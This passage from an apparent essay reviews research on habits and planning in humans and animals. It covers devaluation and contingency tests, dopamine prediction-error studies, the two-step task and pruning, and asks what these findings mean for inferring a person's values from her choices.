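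de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failures to find such an effect. In the first experiment, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant electric shocks to their left or right wrist. One group had 6 practice trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the shock electrodes on one wrist and told the participants that no more shocks would come there. If practice built habits, the second group should have gone on pressing the useless pedal more than the first, but it didn't. A version with loud noises failed as well, as did a task with a different set of rewards and two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment. An effect as large as Tricomi's would have needed only 16 participants to detect, and de Wit and colleagues aimed for at least 24 in every group.

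They inferred that these tests may not be sensitive to how long people practise. If so, people with compulsive disorders who fail the tests may have weak goal-directed control rather than unusually strong habits, and the test result alone would not show which.

Pool and colleagues later repeated Tricomi's experiment at several sites, and Gera and colleagues repeated it using a brain scanner. Both teams also found no effect of training, but they interpreted the result differently. When they sorted participants by behavior, most people in both training groups had barely changed their responses after eating their fill. They argued that the task may create habits within one day, so two more days of training add little.

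Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think these participants still wanted the food. They knew they wouldn't have to eat it during the test, and they could have been saving it for later or pressing because they thought the goal was a high score. To check, the researchers replaced the snacks with money. After training, one of the two outcomes began to cost participants money instead of earning it, so they were less likely to have private reasons to keep pursuing it. Of the 107 people in the analysis, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The extra training again made no difference, but this time most people adjusted their responses. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

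In the money experiment, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had expected one goal-directed group. They found two clusters, though the great majority of participants behaved in a goal-directed way. They also reanalyzed data from Pool's and Gera's experiments and found that people were more likely to look habitual if the snack had lost less of its appeal for them. They hadn't preregistered that analysis, but together with the new experiment it makes habits that form in a day look like the less plausible explanation.

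The dispute shows a limit of using devaluation to learn a person's values. The test identifies a habit only if the experimenter already knows that the person no longer wants the outcome. If she is wrong, she will mistake a desire for a habit. This risk is small with a rat made ill with lithium chloride, but serious with a student who might want some crisps on the way home.

Contingency degradation avoids this problem because the reward keeps its value. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments that used it. In the first, 50 students earned coins by pressing a key when a shape was on the screen. Over three days, they practiced with one shape for 24 two-minute blocks and with another for 6. During practice, a response earned coins with probability 0.6 and doing nothing earned none. In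 the test, a response still earned coins with probability 0.6, but doing nothing earned them with probability 0.9.

A goal-directed person should stop pressing, and pressing did fall by more than half, from 0.90 to 0.38 responses per second for the shape with more practice and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other. The data were about seven times more likely if the extra practice made no difference than if it strengthened the habit. The other two experiments didn't find an effect of practice either. But participants varied widely in whether they noticed the change, so some of the continued pressing may reflect a mistaken belief about what earned coins.

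This doesn't show that people lack habits. Three days is short compared with the years someone spends driving the same route, and adults may be good at holding back a habitual response when they have time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to experiments by Hardwick and others in which people gave the old, practised response when they had to answer very fast, but the correct new one when they had a little longer. The habit was present in both cases but only appeared when goal-directed control was too slow to stop it. This is fairly encouraging for premise 1, because it suggests that giving people time reduces the influence of habit on what they do. Extra time would not help with actions that people never stop to think about.

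### Habits that store no value

In 2019 Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed a rival to the cached-value account of habits. In theirs, a habit involves no value of any kind. Doing something in a situation makes the animal more likely to do it there again, regardless of what came of it. In a simple version, each action has a habit strength H between 0 and 1, which changes after every choice:

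H ← H + α × (A − H).

A is 1 for the action the animal just took and 0 for every other action. The difference A − H is an *action prediction error*, which is large when the animal does something it doesn't usually do in that situation. The formula doesn't include reward. If α is 0.1 and a rat turns left 30 times in a row, H for turning left rises from 0 to about 0.96, whether the rat finds cheese, water or nothing.

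The two accounts lead to different predictions when someone repeatedly does something they dislike. Suppose Grace chooses where she and Harold eat, and for a year she picks a stall in the north lot that Harold can't stand. A cached value for walking north would be low after a year of bad lunches, but a value-free habit would get stronger with every walk. So if the habit is value-free, Harold might head north even when Grace is away, towards food he has never enjoyed.

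Both kinds of habit would fail the devaluation test, so it can't distinguish them. Adams's results are hard to explain by repetition alone, because free food made rats insensitive to devaluation without any extra pressing. But the free food may have weakened goal-directed control, letting a habit of ordinary strength take over. The brain's learning signals would provide more direct evidence. Neuroscientists have long thought that dopamine neurons signal errors in predicting reward. If value-free habits exist, something in the brain should signal errors in predicting actions.

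### Dopamine that tracks actions

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for such a signal in mice. A mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard a short burst of tones. It then got a reward if it went to the port on one side when most tones were low, or to the port on the other side when most were high. A fluorescent sensor measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum while the mice learned.

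In the ventral striatum, at the bottom of the striatum, dopamine behaved much as the usual theory predicts, rising after rewards and dipping when an expected reward didn't come. In the tail, at the back, it rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site and hardly responded to reward. This could have been a plain movement signal, so Greenstreet and colleagues checked whether it depended on how predictable the movement was. The signal shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in their speed and turning explained little of the decline. It was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice after the same sound the time before. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the signal grew again, although the movement was familiar. Rewards larger or smaller than expected made no significant difference to the signal.

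The experimenters then tested whether mice learn from the signal. Mice that lost the dopamine neurons supplying the tail of the striatum learned more slowly and never got as good at the task. In other mice, the experimenters used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as the mouse made its choice. This didn't change that choice, but over the session the mouse became more likely to go the same way. Triggering the release when the outcome arrived had no effect. The mice showed no sign of liking or disliking the stimulation, since they neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received it.

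Action prediction errors can't teach a mouse the task on their own. In a computer model, a learner with only these errors kept choosing at random, because it was repeating its own random choices. A learner with only reward prediction errors could learn the task, and one with both learned it faster. The model also predicted that the value-free part would take over with practice, and the mice's behaviour matched this. Switching off neurons in the tail made little difference early on, but consistently affected choices once a mouse was getting more than about 65 per cent right.

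Together, the recordings and interventions are strong evidence that the tail of the striatum uses a value-free teaching signal in this task. It is less certain whether this signal explains the habits of rats that press levers for food they no longer want. Those habits depend on the dorsolateral striatum, where dopamine also accompanies movement. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest only that the signal there could be of the same kind, and they leave its exact contribution to habits for future work. Dopamine in the tail also responds to threats, and nobody yet knows how this function relates to its role in teaching.

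If some human habits work this way, they pose a different problem for premise 1 than cached values do. A value-free habit reflects no evaluation, not even an outdated one, so there is no desire to infer from it. Under Muehlhauser's plan to set the model-free system aside, discarding such a habit would lose nothing. But an observer who can't tell which actions are habits, and who takes frequent actions as a sign of strong preferences, will be most confident about the actions that are the weakest evidence of what the person wants.

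Greenstreet and colleagues point out that this goes too far for most habits, because an animal usually starts repeating an action to get something it values. The habit then preserves a long-run record of which actions were worth taking. That record can be useful evidence of a person's values, provided that the person first chose the action for its results. But Harold's walks to Grace's favourite stall would leave the same record as walks he had chosen himself.

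### Dopamine that tracks neutral events

*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) suggests that dopamine also helps to build the world model. In an experiment related to Tolman's maze study, rats first experienced pairs of neutral cues without food. Cue A was always followed by B, and C by D. Next, B came with food and D didn't. Finally, the rats encountered A and C again. Neither had ever come with food, but normal rats went to look for food more during A than during C. They had apparently worked out that A leads to B and B leads to food.

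Costa and colleagues recorded dopamine in the nucleus accumbens (part of the ventral striatum) and the dorsomedial striatum. During the first stage, when nothing had particular value, every cue produced a burst of dopamine that shrank with repetition. The bursts for B and D, which the rats could predict from the preceding cue, shrank faster and further than those for A and C. The same sites later showed ordinary reward prediction errors when food arrived.

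Two more groups of rats helped to rule out simpler explanations. In one group, the experimenters reversed each pair, so that B came before A, and the dopamine response to B and D returned at once. Familiarity can't explain this, because the rats had met these cues just as often as before. In the other group, A led to D and C led to B. B and D each still followed another cue, but not the one the rats had learned to expect, and the dopamine response rose again. The rats had therefore learned which cue follows which, and dopamine responded to violations of those expectations.

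The results of the last stage were less clear. Normal rats looked for food more during A than during C, but their dopamine responses to the two cues were similar, which Costa and colleagues had not expected. Switching off the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in inference, removed the difference in behaviour and reduced the dopamine response to A in the nucleus accumbens. The recordings alone can't show that dopamine causes the learning, but Costa and colleagues cite earlier experiments that make a causal role more likely. In those experiments, stimulating or suppressing dopamine neurons changed what rats learned about neutral cues.

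The mouse and rat results are compatible, since they come from different parts of the striatum and concern different kinds of prediction. Together they make it harder to infer an animal's evaluations from its dopamine. Recorded prediction errors could be used to distinguish the rat that prefers cheese from the rat that prefers water only if those errors were about reward. A burst of dopamine when either rat reaches the left room could mean that the rat likes what it found, that it doesn't usually turn left, or that it expected a different room.

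## The two-step task and the dispute over what it shows

A devaluation test changes the worth of a reward once, so the experimenter has one chance to see whether behaviour changes too. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task for people in which the worth of each option keeps changing, so that nearly every trial works as a small devaluation test (*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). Psychologists and neuroscientists have since used this *two-step task* widely to measure how much people plan. The original experiment found a mixture of planning and model-free control. Other researchers have since argued that habit could account for some of the apparent planning, and that most of what looked like habit could come from planning.

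### How the task works

At the start of each trial, the participant picks one of two boxes labelled with Tibetan characters. Box A usually leads to a pink screen and box B to a blue one, but each leads to the other screen 30 per cent of the time. Each screen offers two more boxes, and the one the participant picks gives either a coin or nothing. The odds of reaching each screen never change, but the chance of a coin drifts slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, separately for each of the four final boxes, so the participant has to keep learning which one is best.

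Suppose someone picks A, lands on the blue screen by the rare route and wins a coin there. Count a coin as 1, let every box have a value of 0.5 before the trial, and let each result move a stored value a fifth of the way towards what happened. The winning blue box rises to 0.6. A planner combines this with the odds of reaching each screen:

A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

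The planner switches to B because B is the better way back to the blue screen. A model-free learner stores only how well A and B have paid off. In the simplest version, the coin directly raises A's value to 0.6 while B's stays at 0.5, so this learner picks A again.

The rare route is what makes the difference, because after the usual route both learners react in the same way:

| After choosing A | Model-free learner leans towards | Planner leans towards |
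|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, coin | A | A |
| Rare screen, coin | A | B |
| Usual screen, no coin | B | B |
| Rare screen, no coin | B | A |

Researchers therefore look at how often people repeat their first choice in each of these four cases. They take it as a sign of model-free control if a coin makes repetition more likely whichever route led to it, and as a sign of planning if the coin's effect reverses after a rare route. Many also fit the weighted average of planned and cached values to a person's whole sequence of choices and report the weight *w* on planning. In the example, someone with a *w* of 0.39 would value A at 0.57 and B at 0.53 and stay with A, although planning contributed to both values.

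### The original result

Daw and colleagues tested 17 healthy adults, who each did 201 trials in a brain scanner, with two seconds for each choice. The experimenters had told them that each of the first two boxes led mainly to one screen and that these odds would stay fixed, but not which box led to which screen. Each participant had also done 50 practice trials with other symbols.

The group showed both signs. People were more likely to repeat their first choice after winning a coin, and this effect depended on the route. The median weight was 39 per cent on planning and 61 per cent on model-free values. But the mixture describes the group better than it describes each member. The effect of reward was reliable in 14 people and the effect of the route in 10, but only 7 people reliably showed both. The researchers estimated that the full mixture would best describe 48 per cent of the general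 population, and pure model-free learning 18 per cent.

People also tended to repeat their first choice whatever had happened on the last trial. Value-free habits like those Miller and colleagues proposed would produce this repetition, which does not count toward *w* as either planning or model-free control.

### Habits that look like planning

Akam and colleagues argued in 2015 that an agent can show the planner's pattern without planning. They simulated model-free agents that used a regularity in the task, namely that the location of the last reward is a clue to which first choice is now better. An agent could treat "just won on the blue screen" as a cue and cache separate values for A and B when that cue is present. After enough trials, B would have the higher value there. The agent would then respond to a rare win on the blue screen by choosing B, as a planner does, but without using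 any information about where B leads. Similarly, if Harold has learned to walk south at lunchtime whenever Grace comes back from the south lot looking pleased, he will often find the truck without thinking about where it is.

They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the task can make the standard analysis give wrong results. In some designs, the value of an option at the start of a trial is correlated with what happens on that trial, so comparing one trial with the next can make a model-free agent look like a planner. A correction to the analysis solves this problem, but not the problem of the cleverer habits.

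Those habits take time to learn because the agent has to store eight values instead of two, one for each box after each combination of screen and result. They are therefore a small concern when a person does 201 trials, but a bigger one when an animal has practised for months.

### How little planning earns

A person who can plan may still not do so. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points out that the original task gives people little incentive to plan. Suppose the best box on the blue screen pays 60 per cent of the time and the best box on the pink screen pays 50 per cent. Choosing B instead of A raises the chance of reaching the blue screen from 30 to 70 per cent, and so the chance of a coin by 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 percentage points. The coins on the screen were pounds, but the experimenters paid out only 20 per cent of their value, so the better choice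 was worth less than a penny. Model-free learners will also make that choice much of the time, so planning adds even less.

The same is partly true of versions that reward planning more. In *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex*, Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026) used a version for monkeys in which each final option gave a high, medium or low reward that could change every five to nine trials. With these rewards scored as 2, 1 and 0, their simulated planner earned 1.30 per trial, a model-free learner 1.24 and an agent that chose at random 1.00. The model-free learner's gain over random choice was thus about four fifths of the planner's.

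A low *w* might therefore mean that a person can't plan, or that she sensibly doesn't make the effort for a fraction of a penny. To test whether people adjust how much they plan, Held, Lesage and colleagues, in *When models matter*, used a version in which each trial starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship always flies to the first planet and the other to the second, and the rewards on the planets drift. If a ship from one pair has just reached a good planet, a planner knows at once which ship to take from the other pair, whereas a model-free learner has to find out separately. Knowing the routes therefore helps much more when the pairs alternate than when the same pair keeps coming up, because repeating the last successful choice then works nearly as well. Held and colleagues varied how often the pairs alternated, and concluded that the demands of the environment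 guide the balance between the two kinds of control. If so, a person's *w* is not a fixed fact about her, and she may plan more when choosing a job than when choosing a Tibetan character in an experiment.

### Plans that look like habits

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare raised the opposite possibility to Akam's, that someone who relies only on planning but misunderstands the task can look partly model-free.

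*Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) used simulations to show that the standard analysis can classify agents that choose purely by planning as a mixture of planning and model-free learning. One such agent wrongly believed that a certain first symbol was unlucky and halved the value of whatever came after it. Another learned much more from what happened after the usual route (learning rate 0.8) than after a rare one (0.2).

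The agent with two learning rates shows how this happens. Suppose again that all values start at 0.5. If the agent picks A, reaches the pink screen as usual and wins, the pink box rises to 0.9, and A is then worth 0.16 more than B. If it picks A, reaches the blue screen by the rare route and wins, the blue box rises only to 0.6, and A is then worth 0.04 less than B. If the agent learned equally from both routes, these two effects would cancel out. Instead, averaged over the two routes, a win favours A by 0.06. On average, then, a win makes the agent more likely to repeat its choice, and a researcher will read this as model-free control. A participant could easily behave like this if she thought the rare routes were glitches and paid little attention to what followed them.

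Feher da Silva and Hare then wrote instructions that were harder to misunderstand. They turned the task into a story about magic carpets or spaceships, which included a reason why the traveller sometimes ends up in the wrong place. The odds and rewards were the same as in the original task. The weights on planning were much higher than in earlier data:

| Version | People | Median weight on planning | Range of the middle half |
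|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Daw and colleagues | 17 | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
| Repeat of the original, Kool and colleagues | 206 | 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.66 |
| Magic carpets | 21 | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| Spaceships | 24 | 0.79 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

They found this unexpectedly while studying habits, as they recall in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, a later post with almost the same title. Neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain why rewards sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice. The researchers decided that the participants must have misunderstood the task, so they explained it with a story, an idea borrowed from a version for children. They expected the story to reduce confusion, but were surprised that the signs of model-free learning disappeared too.

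In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) conclude that people given detailed instructions make mainly planned choices, with "little, if any, simple model-free influence". The median planning weight was below 0.8, while a pure planner should have a weight of 1, but they argue that the weight is unreliable because a planner with a wrong model also scores below 1.

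That answer is consistent with the simulations, but if every remaining trace of model-free control counts as another misunderstanding, no data from the task could show that people use cached values. Feher da Silva and Hare therefore need separate evidence of misunderstanding, and they have some from the spaceship version, where the same first choice could appear in displays that looked different but meant the same thing. If the effect of reward came from cached values attached to what people had seen, it should have been weaker when the display changed. It was about equally strong, as one would expect if people understood that the displays meant the same thing but misunderstood some other part of the task.

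Feher da Silva and colleagues reported in 2023 that instructions which led to more accurate planning also reduced mental effort. This counts against the usual explanation that people fall back on cached values because planning is tiring. Some people may be working hard because they don't understand the task, in which case a better explanation would improve their planning and reduce their effort. Planning may still be tiring in harder tasks, since this one has only two short steps and four final options.

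### Whether better instructions settle it

A group at the Autonomous University of Madrid repeated the magic carpet experiment in a preregistered study with 59 people, more than in the original. Participants again showed a mixture, and their weights on planning were clearly lower than Feher da Silva and Hare had found with the same instructions. Excluding everyone who had failed a question about the rules made no meaningful difference, although a questionnaire can miss some misunderstandings, such as a vague feeling that one symbol is unlucky. The study is still the best direct evidence against the claim that good instructions make people pure planners.

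The Madrid researchers also suspected that the task makes it hard for habits to form. The boxes normally swap sides at random, so a participant can't get used to pressing the left key for a certain box. When another 59 people played with the boxes in fixed positions, the effect of reward regardless of route was somewhat larger. But the difference only just reached significance in a one-sided test and didn't show up in *w*, so the support for this idea is weak.

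The story versions are also unusual because they explain the task, whereas most people have to learn how the world works without being told. In 2022 Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues published an experiment in which healthy volunteers and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder started without an explanation. According to Neuroscience News' *How Good Are We at Finding Optimal Solutions to Complex Problems?*, the researchers fully explained the task to some participants after three sessions and let the rest continue without an explanation. In the fourth session, almost everyone who had heard the explanation planned, including the patients. Most of the others kept choosing in what the researchers classed as a model-free way.

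In the first three sessions, people without an explanation may have relied on cached values, or they may have planned with a wrong idea of the routes. Both would produce the same choices. The fourth session is more informative, because being told something doesn't change a cached value. If people chose differently once someone had explained the task, they must have been able to plan all along but lacked a good enough world model. This also bears on the claim that people with compulsive disorders have weak goal-directed control. At least in this task, the patients planned about as well as anyone else once they understood it.

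The older reading of the task is still in use. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025), which studied people with alcohol use disorder, fitted the usual weighted average and again reported a mixture, with a mean weight of 0.63 on planning. That is higher than the original 0.39, but without a separate check on what the participants believed, we can't tell how much of the remaining 0.37 was habit and how much was confusion.

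### What brain signals add

If the brain had two separate systems, researchers might be able to identify the model-free one by its learning signal, even when choices are ambiguous. Daw and colleagues had expected to find that signal in the ventral striatum, where brain scans regularly show activity that follows reward prediction errors. According to the standard theory, those errors come from cached values, so the signal should not depend on which box leads to which screen, even in a person whose choices do.

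Assuming that some of the expected reward came from planning explained the error signal better, and people who planned more in their choices also tended to show more planning in the signal. Daw and colleagues took this as a challenge to the idea of a separate model-free learner. The result was also odd because a planner doesn't need this kind of error to learn. It has to learn which screens follow which boxes and what each final box pays, but it doesn't have to keep a running total of how well each first choice has turned out.

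One explanation they offered is that planning helps to train the cached values. A person would work out what to do, store the answer, and later act on it. Cached values would then reflect past planning as well as past rewards. That would make Muehlhauser's plan to discard the model-free system less attractive, because it would also discard a record of some of the planning system's evaluations.

Later work has undermined the finding that this explanation was meant to account for. Feher da Silva and colleagues argued in the 2023 paper that flaws in earlier analyses had probably made the signal look mixed. Using analyses they considered more appropriate, they found no evidence of model-free prediction errors in the ventral striatum. This result can't show that no such errors exist, because brain scans measure blood oxygen, which reflects several kinds of activity at once. But the ventral striatum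 is where the standard theory most clearly predicted a model-free signal.

Recordings from single neurons avoid some of these problems. Miranda and colleagues recorded 661 neurons in two rhesus monkeys while they did the two-step task. The neurons were in the frontal cortex (anterior cingulate and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex) and the striatum (caudate and putamen). For each trial, the researchers calculated how a planner and a model-free learner would each have valued the two first-step options, then checked which values the neurons' activity followed.

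Planning signals dominated the recordings. In the anterior cingulate, 30 per cent of neurons followed only the planner's values and not the model-free ones, and another 18 per cent followed both. In the other three areas, between 19 and 24 per cent followed only the planner's values and between 4 and 8 per cent followed both. The anterior cingulate also carried information about whether the monkey had taken the usual or the rare route, and kept it until the reward appeared. A planner needs this information to decide which first option to credit for the reward.

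After the usual route, caudate activity rose more with the value of the option the monkey had chosen, but after a rare route, it rose more with the value of the option the monkey had passed up. This reversal is hard to explain with simple cached values. When A has unexpectedly led to the place where B usually leads, B's value better predicts what comes next. The caudate neurons adjusted within about a fifth of a second.

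Neurons in the caudate and putamen also fired more for a larger reward and less if the previous reward had been large, which is typical of a reward prediction error. Miranda and colleagues point out that a planner and a model-free learner use the same error when the reward appears, so this firing is not clear evidence of the missing model-free signal. It also doesn't conflict with the 2023 reanalysis, which concerned the ventral striatum in people, whereas these recordings came from the upper part of the striatum in monkeys.

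Akam's objection applies fully here, because the monkeys had practised the task extensively before the recordings began. Miranda and colleagues accept that a sophisticated model-free learner, which treats the recent pattern of rewards as a hidden state of the world, could produce signals like a planner's. Training might also have made the monkeys plan more. Miranda and colleagues told a reviewer that planning had dominated steadily over weeks of testing, but they agreed that this couldn't show how the monkeys chose while they were still learning the task. They also agreed that recordings alone can't establish that these neurons drive the choices. The paper makes it more likely that a primate brain represents the results of planning, but not that it has a separate planning system, since many of the same neurons in the anterior cingulate carried both kinds of value.

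### Two tests outside the task

A more direct approach is to look for planning in brain activity. If a person considers where a choice leads, her brain should represent the steps ahead before she reaches them. Doll and colleagues tested this in 2015 with a sequential task in which the paths to reward contained pictures of different kinds of object. Each kind produces a recognisable pattern of brain activity, so the researchers could look for signs of a path before the person took it. Choices that reflected planning went along with signs of the future path at the moment of decision. Where these signs were stronger, the prediction errors associated with model-free learning were weaker.

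This helps with Akam's problem. An agent that has learned "after a win on the blue screen, choose B" doesn't need to represent what follows B, so it shouldn't show these signs. But the evidence is correlational. A person might picture the path because she has already decided to take it, and an agent with a successor representation would also have reason to activate the states it expects to visit.

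The two-step task can't rule out the successor representation, because the odds of reaching each screen never change. Stored predictions about which screen follows A therefore stay accurate, and an agent that combined them with up-to-date rewards would behave much like a planner. Momennejad and colleagues addressed this in 2017 by changing the routes. People first learned two chains of states, one leading to a large reward and the other to a small one. They then started partway along each chain and discovered a change. For some, the rewards at the two ends had swapped. For others, the rewards were the same, but the chains now crossed over, so that each middle state led to the other end. The researchers then asked people which of the two original starting points they preferred, which nobody had revisited since the change.

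In both cases the better starting point had become the worse one. A planner would notice this either way, but an agent with only a successor representation would miss the crossed routes, like the rat whose rooms were swapped. People revised their preferences after both kinds of change, but more successfully after a change in reward. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people probably combine planning with stored predictions. Part of the difference could arise because people find a new route harder to learn than a new reward, but the result does suggest that a person who passes the two-step task needn't be computing everything afresh.

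### What the dispute means for premise 1

Premise 1 requires that influences other than planning be absent or separable from planning. If most apparent model-free control in the two-step task is planning with a mistaken model, there is less to separate, and even the strong version of the planning hypothesis looks more plausible than it did in 2011. The Madrid results make it doubtful that mistaken models account for most of this apparent control. But people plan a good deal in this task, and instructions can make them plan much more even when the odds and rewards stay the same.

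That conclusion covers a narrow range of behaviour. The people in these experiments chose between new symbols, usually for an hour or so, after being told at least part of how the task worked, so they had no time to form the kind of habit that builds up over years. The model-free part of their choices may not measure the same thing as habit in the devaluation test. Gillan and colleagues found in 2015 that it didn't predict who would keep working for a devalued reward, and in the same year Economides and colleagues found that people who practised the two-step task for longer planned more. If the task measured habit, practice should have made them plan less, but the increase makes sense if people gradually work out the rules. So even if Feher da Silva and Hare are right about the two-step task, Harold could still turn towards the north lot for a month after the truck has gone.

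Mistaken planning would also make it hard for an observer to infer what someone values. For example, the agent who thinks a certain symbol is unlucky wants coins as much as anyone, but she avoids that symbol even when it is the best route to them. An observer who knows the real odds and assumes she does too will conclude that she dislikes the symbol or doesn't care much about money. If he instead treats her choices as partly habit and discounts them, he will throw away good evidence that she wants coins. Separating planning from habit would not fix either mistake. He would have to find out what she believes about the symbol, either by asking her or by explaining the task properly and seeing whether she still avoids it.

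## How the brain sets the worth of outcomes

An observer who knew everything a person believed would still have to find out how much she values each outcome. According to Premise 2, the brain represents these values separately from its world model, just as the formula for Harold's lunch separates R from P. Some experiments strongly support this premise for simple rewards such as salt. But the brain seems to evaluate outcomes in more than one way, and some evaluations affect which outcomes a person considers at all.

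### Pavlovian responses and pruning

A Pavlovian response can keep an animal from getting the food it wants. In Hershberger's experiment, chicks chased receding food. Similarly, *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) describes how pigeons keep pecking a light that signals food even when every peck cancels the food.

The weaker version of the planning hypothesis is consistent with these chicks' behavior. Their reflex competes with any plan they might have, and an observer who knew about the reflex could allow for it and correctly infer that the chicks want food.

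Huys and colleagues' own experiment is harder to account for, because the reflex seems to act within the planning itself. People used two buttons to move between six boxes on a screen, and each move won or lost a fixed number of points. On each trial they started from a random box and had to find the sequence of two to eight moves with the best total. A few moves carried a large loss of 140, 100 or 70 points, depending on the group.

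One good three-move route from box 3 lost 20 points twice and won 20 once. Another began with the large loss, lost 20 more and then won 140.

| Large loss | Total through the large loss | Total avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | −20 | −20 |
| 100 | +20 | −20 |
| 70 | +50 | −20 |

When the large loss was small enough to be worth taking, people were willing to take it if only three moves remained. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and so missed the gain that followed it.

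Huys and colleagues use the term *pruning* for cases where someone thinking through a sequence meets a large loss and stops considering what comes after it. A model that always searched to the end of the sequence predicted 77 per cent of choices. The model fit better when it had one probability of stopping the search after a large loss and another of stopping it elsewhere. Adding a simple attraction to boxes that had usually been profitable improved the fit further, and the model then predicted 91 per cent of choices.

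That attraction resembles the chicks' behaviour. Box 1 was valuable because the next move from it could win 140. When people were in box 6 with one move left, they could lose 20 by moving to box 1 or gain 20 with the other move. They still chose box 1 on about 40 per cent of these trials, although they would have no move left to win the 140.

People may sometimes have a good reason to prune. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) models a planner who looks further along a branch only if the expected benefit outweighs the time it takes. Suppose her best plan so far is worth 0 and a branch that starts with a loss looks like −70. If looking one step further would typically shift that estimate by about 20, it will almost never lift the branch above 0, and the expected benefit is less than a hundredth of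 a point. If it would typically shift the estimate by 100, the benefit is about 14 points and she should probably look. A large loss is therefore often a sensible place to stop. But Huys and colleagues' participants seem to have pruned about as readily when it lost them points as when it didn't, since letting the three groups differ in how much they pruned didn't improve Huys and colleagues' model. That fits a reflex better than a careful weighing of benefit against time.

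Pruning is a bigger problem for the planning hypothesis than the chicks' reflex is. Removing the reflex would leave any plan a chick had intact, but a person who prunes never finishes her plan. She may know perfectly well where every move leads, so her stored world model can still be separate from her evaluations. However, the predictions she uses depend on what she dislikes, whereas the formula assumes that she first predicts the outcomes and then evaluates them.

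Pruning can badly mislead an observer who assumes that the person choosing considered every route. If someone in the 70-point group avoids the loss, the observer can explain her choice only by supposing that a lost point matters to her at least 2.4 times as much as a won one. Yet she takes the same loss in a shorter problem. Huys and colleagues also found that people with more symptoms of low mood pruned more, so two people with identical tastes could make different choices.

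### The salt experiment

The best evidence that animals keep predictions apart from evaluations comes from an experiment in which rats' aversion to a salt cue turned into attraction. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘Wanting’*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the cage walls. One lever, together with a sound, signalled a squirt of solution about three times as salty as seawater, delivered into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. A second lever with a different sound signalled sugar solution, and a third signalled nothing. Nothing the rats did affected whether they received the liquids. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

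After at least 50 pairings of each kind, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe sodium shortage. The rats had never been in this state. The next day the levers came out without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared that day, the rats went to it, grasped, sniffed and nibbled it, and pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They showed no more interest than before in the sugar lever or the lever that signalled nothing.

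The rats didn't taste the strong salt solution again until later that day. This time they licked their lips and paws, as rats do for sugar, instead of gaping in disgust as they had before. Once their sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its appeal, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

A fixed cached value can't explain this, because it would have stayed negative until the rat tasted salt in its new state. The rats must have stored the link between the lever and salt separately from how good or bad salt was, as premise 2 requires. The large effect in nearly every rat makes up for the small number of rats. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes earlier experiments that also support this conclusion. In these, rats learned to associate a sour or bitter taste with salt. When short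 of sodium for the first time, they sought out the sour or bitter drink even without salt in it.

The experiment doesn't show that rats plan, because a successor representation or Millidge and colleagues' learner could switch just as quickly. Gnawing a metal lever is also a poor plan for getting salt, since the lever had never had any effect. Robinson and Berridge interpret the behaviour as a Pavlovian response and say the cue became "wanted", by which they mean that it attracted the rats whether or not they had an explicit goal.

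They describe the change with the formula of Zhang and colleagues. If only the coming squirt matters, the pull of a cue is

V = *r* + log κ,

where *r* is the value the animal learned and κ depends on its current state. In the state in which it learned, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the cue keeps its old value. If *r* is −2 and κ rises to 20, V becomes about −2 + 3 = +1, and the rat approaches. The formula captures the reversal but not how the brain knows which cue to reverse. If κ applied to every cue, the sugar lever should have become more attractive too, unless the rats already liked it as much as they could. Robinson and Berridge therefore suppose that the lever brings back a memory of saltiness, which the brain evaluates afresh.

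A reward function can account for this by including the animal's needs. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) uses a drive function, which measures how far the body is from its ideal state. In models of this kind, an outcome is rewarding if it reduces that distance. Suppose the ideal sodium level is 100 and a squirt of salt adds 5. A rat at 99 would end up at 104, so its distance would grow from 1 to 4 and the salt would be worth −3. For a rat at 90, the distance would shrink from 10 to 5 and the salt would be worth +5. Anyone who wanted to know what the rat values would need the rule, which stays the same, because a list of what each outcome is worth now could be wrong once the rat's sodium level changes.

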